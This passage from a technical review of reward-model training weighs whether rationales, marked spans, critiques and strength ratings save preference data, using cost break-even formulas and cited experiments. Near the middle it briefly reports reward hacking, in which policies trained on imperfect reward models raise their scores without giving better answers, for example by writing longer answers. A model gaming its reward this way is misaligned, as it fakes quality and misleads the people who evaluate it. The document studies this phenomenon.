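In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same strength ratings helped when used to multiply the loss but not when used as a margin, so whether an annotation saves any data can depend on how it enters the loss. Multiplying the loss by 3 for a "much better" pair has the same effect on the total loss as including that pair three times. This gives more weight to pairs whose labels are more likely to be right, but it adds no information about why the answer was better.

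The multiplier's gain of 1.2 points on RewardBench could be due to chance. At an accuracy of about 92%, the 95% interval for the difference between two models is about ±1.4 points if their errors are independent, and narrower if their errors overlap. The annotators also wrote justifications for their choices, but the gain came from the ratings alone. Without a scaling curve for plain preference labels on the same data, we can't calculate how much preference data either annotation saves.

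### The ratios side by side

| Annotation and study | Range tested | Equivalence ratio | Main missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale as training target, Just and colleagues | 1,000–12,000 pairs | About 3 at a 60% win rate; a lower bound near 1 at 66% | Scaling curve corrected for length; shuffled rationales against plain DPO |
| Reason as strict constraint, Hwang and colleagues | 200–2,000 pairs per task | With swapped colours, more than 4 on Pick from 500 pairs; no measurable saving with unchanged colours | Human reasons; wrong reasons; larger and more varied plain sets |
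| Reason as extra loss, Hwang and colleagues | 200–2,000 pairs per task | Scattered around 1 | Separate labels for each feature, as in the original method |
| Self-written critique, Ankner and colleagues | One training set | None | Plain curve; equal reasoning without critiques |
| Rubric for each pair, Liu, Yan and colleagues | 1,000–12,000 pairs for the generator | None | Plain curve; the teacher as judge; training on the teacher's verdicts |
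| Strength rating, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 7,118 pairs | None | Plain curve |

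## Deciding whether the saving is worth having

An extra annotation that replaces thousands of plain pairs may still not be worth buying, because it can cost more than those pairs or raise reward-model accuracy without improving the policy.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a plain pair costs c and the annotation adds a. Then n enriched pairs cost n(c + a). With an equivalence ratio of r, the same accuracy takes rn plain pairs, which cost rnc. The annotation pays for itself when

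r > 1 + a/c.

The same rule applies to someone who already owns n plain pairs. Annotating all of them costs na, while the (r − 1)n extra plain pairs needed for the same improvement cost (r − 1)nc. If only a share s of the pairs is annotated, the threshold for r falls to 1 + sa/c. Partial annotation would suit cases like the cube-picking task, where giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs produced most of the benefit.

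The ratio a/c can be calculated from seconds as well as dollars. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking spans raised the annotation time from 419 to 455 seconds per pair. That makes a/c about 0.09, so marking spans is worthwhile if r exceeds 1.09. If the responses were short enough to compare in a minute, the same 36 extra seconds would raise the threshold to 1.6.

Written critiques by people cost more, but it is hard to find out how much more. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls collecting such data the most opaque part of adapting a language model. He also notes that richer feedback is harder to collect and that developers seldom use it extensively. The last row of the table therefore uses invented times of 7 minutes to choose and 14 more to write two careful critiques.

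| Annotation | a/c | Break-even ratio | Accuracy gain needed at 1.1 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans, long responses (measured) | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.13 points |
| Spans, short responses (assumed) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.75 points |
| Two written critiques (assumed) | 2 | 3 | 1.7 points |

Cheap spans break even at a gain of 0.13 points, which is too small for any ordinary experiment to detect, so nobody can show directly that they do. But a buyer whose spans turn out to be useless has wasted only 8% of the budget, whereas useless critiques at the assumed price would waste two thirds of it.

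The uncertainty in r therefore matters more for expensive annotations. In the earlier example of a three-point gap in accuracy, the interval for r ran from 1.7 to 26. The whole interval lies above the 1.09 needed for the spans, so they would be a safe purchase. The critiques would need a ratio of 3, which falls inside the interval, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would be worth buying.

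Collecting a new kind of annotation also has fixed costs. Lambert puts a typical human-data contract at about $500,000 and says that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they settle their goals and methods. Complicated annotations probably prolong that stage. If they add a fixed cost F, the threshold becomes

r > 1 + a/c + F/(nc).

At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, 419 seconds of work costs about $3.50. If F is $50,000, the threshold for spans is 2.5 with 10,000 pairs and 1.2 with 100,000, so an annotation that saves money in a large project may not do so in a small one.

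### What the span study measured

The 36 extra seconds are surprisingly few, because an average pair of responses had about ten marked spans and 40 ticked reasons, which hardly anyone could add in that time. Perhaps marking the spans replaced some of the thinking that annotators otherwise do before they choose. CH-Wang and colleagues removed unusually long and short times, but they give no confidence interval for either average, so a buyer should time a pilot before relying on the 9% figure.

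The researchers used the spans to create new preference pairs, not to train a reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 277 responses to difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. After people marked the responses, the same model rewrote each one, fixing the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. The researchers treated each version as better than the one before it, which gave 1,303 pairs. They then trained the model directly on these pairs, or on simpler alternatives.

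The table compares the resulting policies by Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The human ratings come from four people who made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. The other ratings come from a language model that made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The brackets contain 95% intervals for the difference from the best policy.

| Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
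|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choices between two responses | 1,465 (−247 to −4) | 1,376 (−291 to −207) |
| Original and first rewrite | 1,525 (−183 to +52) | 1,435 (−232 to −147) |
| Original and final rewrite | 1,612 (−155 to +52) | 1,617 (−57 to +31) |
| Every rewriting step, reduced to 277 pairs | 1,620 (−120 to +105) | 1,602 (−76 to +28) |
| Every rewriting step, all 1,303 pairs | 1,634 | 1,629 |

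In a footnote, CH-Wang and colleagues describe the result as a rise in rating from 1,612 to 1,634 for 9% more annotation time, but both of those policies used the marked spans. The policy trained on ordinary preference labels was rated 1,465, which corresponds to a win rate of about 73% for the 1,634 policy against it. With human judges, the interval for that win rate runs from 51% to 81%, so the advantage could be tiny. The model judge's ratings are much less uncertain.

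Unlike the others, the policy trained on ordinary choices also skipped an initial stage in which the model learned to imitate the final rewrites. That stage didn't raise the rating by itself (1,377, against 1,383 for the original model), but it may have made the later training more effective. More importantly, the researchers didn't test a control in which the language model found and fixed faults without human marks, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting alone.

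CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method produces 10.4 pairs in the time it takes to collect one ordinary choice. They warn against simply counting pairs, and in their own results, using all 1,303 pairs instead of 277 raised the human rating by only 14 points, well within the error. Several rewrites of one response evidently teach the model much less than the same number of pairs from different prompts. The study has no scaling curve for ordinary choices and therefore no equivalence ratio, so it can't confirm that the spans exceed their low threshold.

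### Paying for a critique at every score

For the reward models behind the forty-pairs claim, the cost of critiques continues after training. Let t be the cost of one critique and S the number of responses that the reward model will score. The saving in training data is n((r − 1)c − a), and the critiques have used it up when

S = n((r − 1)c − a) / t.

This example uses 5,000 pairs with two critiques each, so a = 2t, and assumes that a critique costs $0.002. The table compares human labels at $3.50 a pair with language-model labels at an assumed $0.01 a pair.

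| Equivalence ratio | Responses scored before the saving is gone, human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 million | 40,000 |
| 18 | 149 million | 415,000 |
| 40 | 341 million | 965,000 |

The prices are illustrative, but the number of responses depends only on the ratio of c to t, so it is easy to recalculate for other prices. With human labels, the saving lasts for a long time. With model labels, one training run may use it up, since 40,000 prompts with 16 answers each need 640,000 critiques. A chatbot that writes 16 answers and shows the user the best one would use up the saving in the top left cell after about 1.1 million questions.

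Annotations used only as training targets or constraints don't have this drawback. The self-critiquing models of Ankner and colleagues have a version of it, because writing a critique before each score takes computing time and slows every step of policy training.

### Accuracy and the trained policy

Developers choose reward models by how well the models classify preferences, although the goal is a better policy. Lambert calls accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench "a proxy for a proxy".

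Accuracy ignores how far apart two scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers a policy is likely to write. Suppose the policy writes answers A and B to the Rome question equally often. One reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both rank the pair correctly, but the first has a variance of 0.25 and the second has a variance of 0.0001, and the second pushes the policy towards A only a fiftieth as strongly.

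Rescaling the scores would solve the problem in this example. It doesn't help if the reward model uses most of its range for answers the policy almost never writes, such as gibberish, and gives nearly equal scores to the rest.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. A variance a thousand times lower therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make it fast if it scores a single good answer far above everything else. The second proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, and it does not establish how common such reward models are.

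In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the prompts had answers written by the policy itself rather than taken from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model used the true reward's scores squeezed closer together, so it still ranked every pair correctly.

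| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Squeezed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | 66.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 58.7 | 100 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) | 63.0 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 100 |

The squeezed reward improved the policy, Pythia-2.8B, much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first few passes over the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

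After one pass, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, at 0.94. Six reward models are too few for precise correlations, and one of them was built to be slow. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement.

The choice of test answers may matter more for a comparison of annotations. The reward model trained without any of the policy's answers was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on what the policy wrote. On UltraFeedback, it beat the model trained only on the policy's answers by 13.2 points, which would look like a 4,000-fold saving in data at 1.1 points per doubling of the data. But Razin and colleagues found that models trained without the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended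 to cause reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with policy improvement and predicted it much less well than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy.

### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

Accuracy is a better guide when the reward model only chooses among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to each prompt in seven benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

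Picking the best of several answers is still harder than ranking a pair. Of the reward models that Zhou and Li (2026) tested on pairs in *RMGAP*, the most accurate ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly but picked the right answer from four only 49.2% of the time. Those tests asked for answers suited to different users' styles.

A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy's average score on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60.3 with every well-matched reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. DPO reached the same level on the same preference data. An annotation that raised a reward model's score from 50 to 68 would therefore have appeared to save an enormous amount of data but hardly changed the policy's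 performance. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint across several training settings, which may have hidden some of the weaker models' faults.

Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. In these cases, some of the best reward models on the benchmark did not improve the policy at all. A developer who changes the base model to get the most from an annotation could therefore lose more than the annotation gains.

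Later studies also find benchmark accuracy unreliable. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, but reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always give better results. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

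The benefit of training a judge can also depend on when policy training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with a four-billion-parameter judge before and after the judge was trained for its task. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy with the trained judge reached an Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy with the untrained judge. When the judges answered immediately, the policy with the trained judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

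*R-Align* (2026) is especially relevant to rationales because its reward models write reasons for their judgments. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between 73% and 76%. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a stricter score that also takes the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95. Rationales might thus improve a policy while hardly changing accuracy, in which case an equivalence ratio based on accuracy would be too low. However, accuracy can't predict much when all the models are within three points of one another.

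Even best-of-N results may be hard to predict when preferences are personal. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models' rankings on three benchmarks had correlations of 0.09 to 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.03 to 0.37 with PPO results. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, so the true correlations could be quite different.

### How the best achievable reward grows with data

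Aouad and colleagues measured how the number of plain pairs affects the reward a policy can achieve, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators, and trained smaller reward models ("proxies") with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The training set had 1,000 prompts from the website Chatbot Arena, each with 600 answers from the same language model, grouped into 300 pairs. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

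To test a proxy, Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The proxy chose the best of N answers, for N up to 8,192, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored its choices. They recorded the highest average score over all values of N, because choosing among too many answers can exploit the proxy's errors and lower the true reward.

They fitted this peak gain with a + b·f(M), where a is an intercept and f is one of four functions. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M had an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for the square root of M and 0.571 for M itself. M and its square root can be ruled out, but a test found no significant difference between log M and its square root (p = 1.000). With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than its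 square root did. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root of log M was significantly better, although its R² fell to about 0.97 for the largest.

The formula comes from a theoretical model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a fraction p of them suit a given prompt. The policy can't do better than choose the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of k normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log k) above average. A limit K on how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, imposes a second cap. Aouad and colleagues prove that

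gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Data and optimisation therefore have to increase together. If training stops while the policy is still close to its starting point, K sets the limit, and more pairs add nothing. Neither would an annotation that acts like more pairs. This might help explain the plateau in the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, but nobody has tested that.

The proof would still hold if annotators gave the exact reward of every answer instead of a preference label. In this model, with many pairs and a fixed p, even exact rewards could raise the gain by at most about 41% over well-chosen plain comparisons. But the model assumes that rewards are independent, so it leaves out the main reason to expect rationales to help, which is that learning why one answer is good can tell us about others.

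### What a forty-fold saving would buy

If the policy's gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 5,000 to 200,000 pairs would multiply it by √(12.21/8.52), or 1.20. So if an annotation with an equivalence ratio of 40 had the same effect as forty times as many plain pairs, it would improve the gain by only 20%.

| Equivalence ratio | Increase in gain with 5,000 pairs | With 50,000 pairs |
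|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 40 | 20% | 16% |

These percentages leave out the intercept in the fitted curves, so they aren't the curves' predictions. A negative intercept would make the percentages larger, and a positive one would make them smaller. The share of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 pairs doesn't depend on the intercept. Going from 5,000 to 200,000 pairs provides 56% of that rise if the gain follows √(log M), and 59% if it follows log M. The forty-fold increase therefore matters a great deal within the range tested, even if it adds only a modest percentage to the total gain.

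Aouad and colleagues did not test enriched data or train a policy. Apart from using best-of-N, they reweighted existing answers to approximate the result of reinforcement learning. Their 5,000 pairs would come from about 17 prompts, whereas preference datasets usually have far more prompts and only a few pairs for each. The proxies trained in batches of 600 pairs, so they took one optimisation step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Some of the rise attributed to data may come from the additional steps.

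The value of a saving also depends on what the developer would otherwise have bought. Replacing 195,000 plain pairs at $3.50 each saves $682,500 only if the developer would have bought them. A developer who would have stopped at 5,000 pairs instead gets a better policy for the price of the critiques, which is about $20,000 if the reward model scores 10 million responses at $0.002 each. The same sum would buy 5,700 more plain pairs, which would raise the gain by about 4% in the pure √(log M) form. At that level of use, the critiques do better than the extra pairs if their equivalence ratio is above about 2.1, but on a checkpoint that has already learned from preference data, the ratio might not reach even 1.
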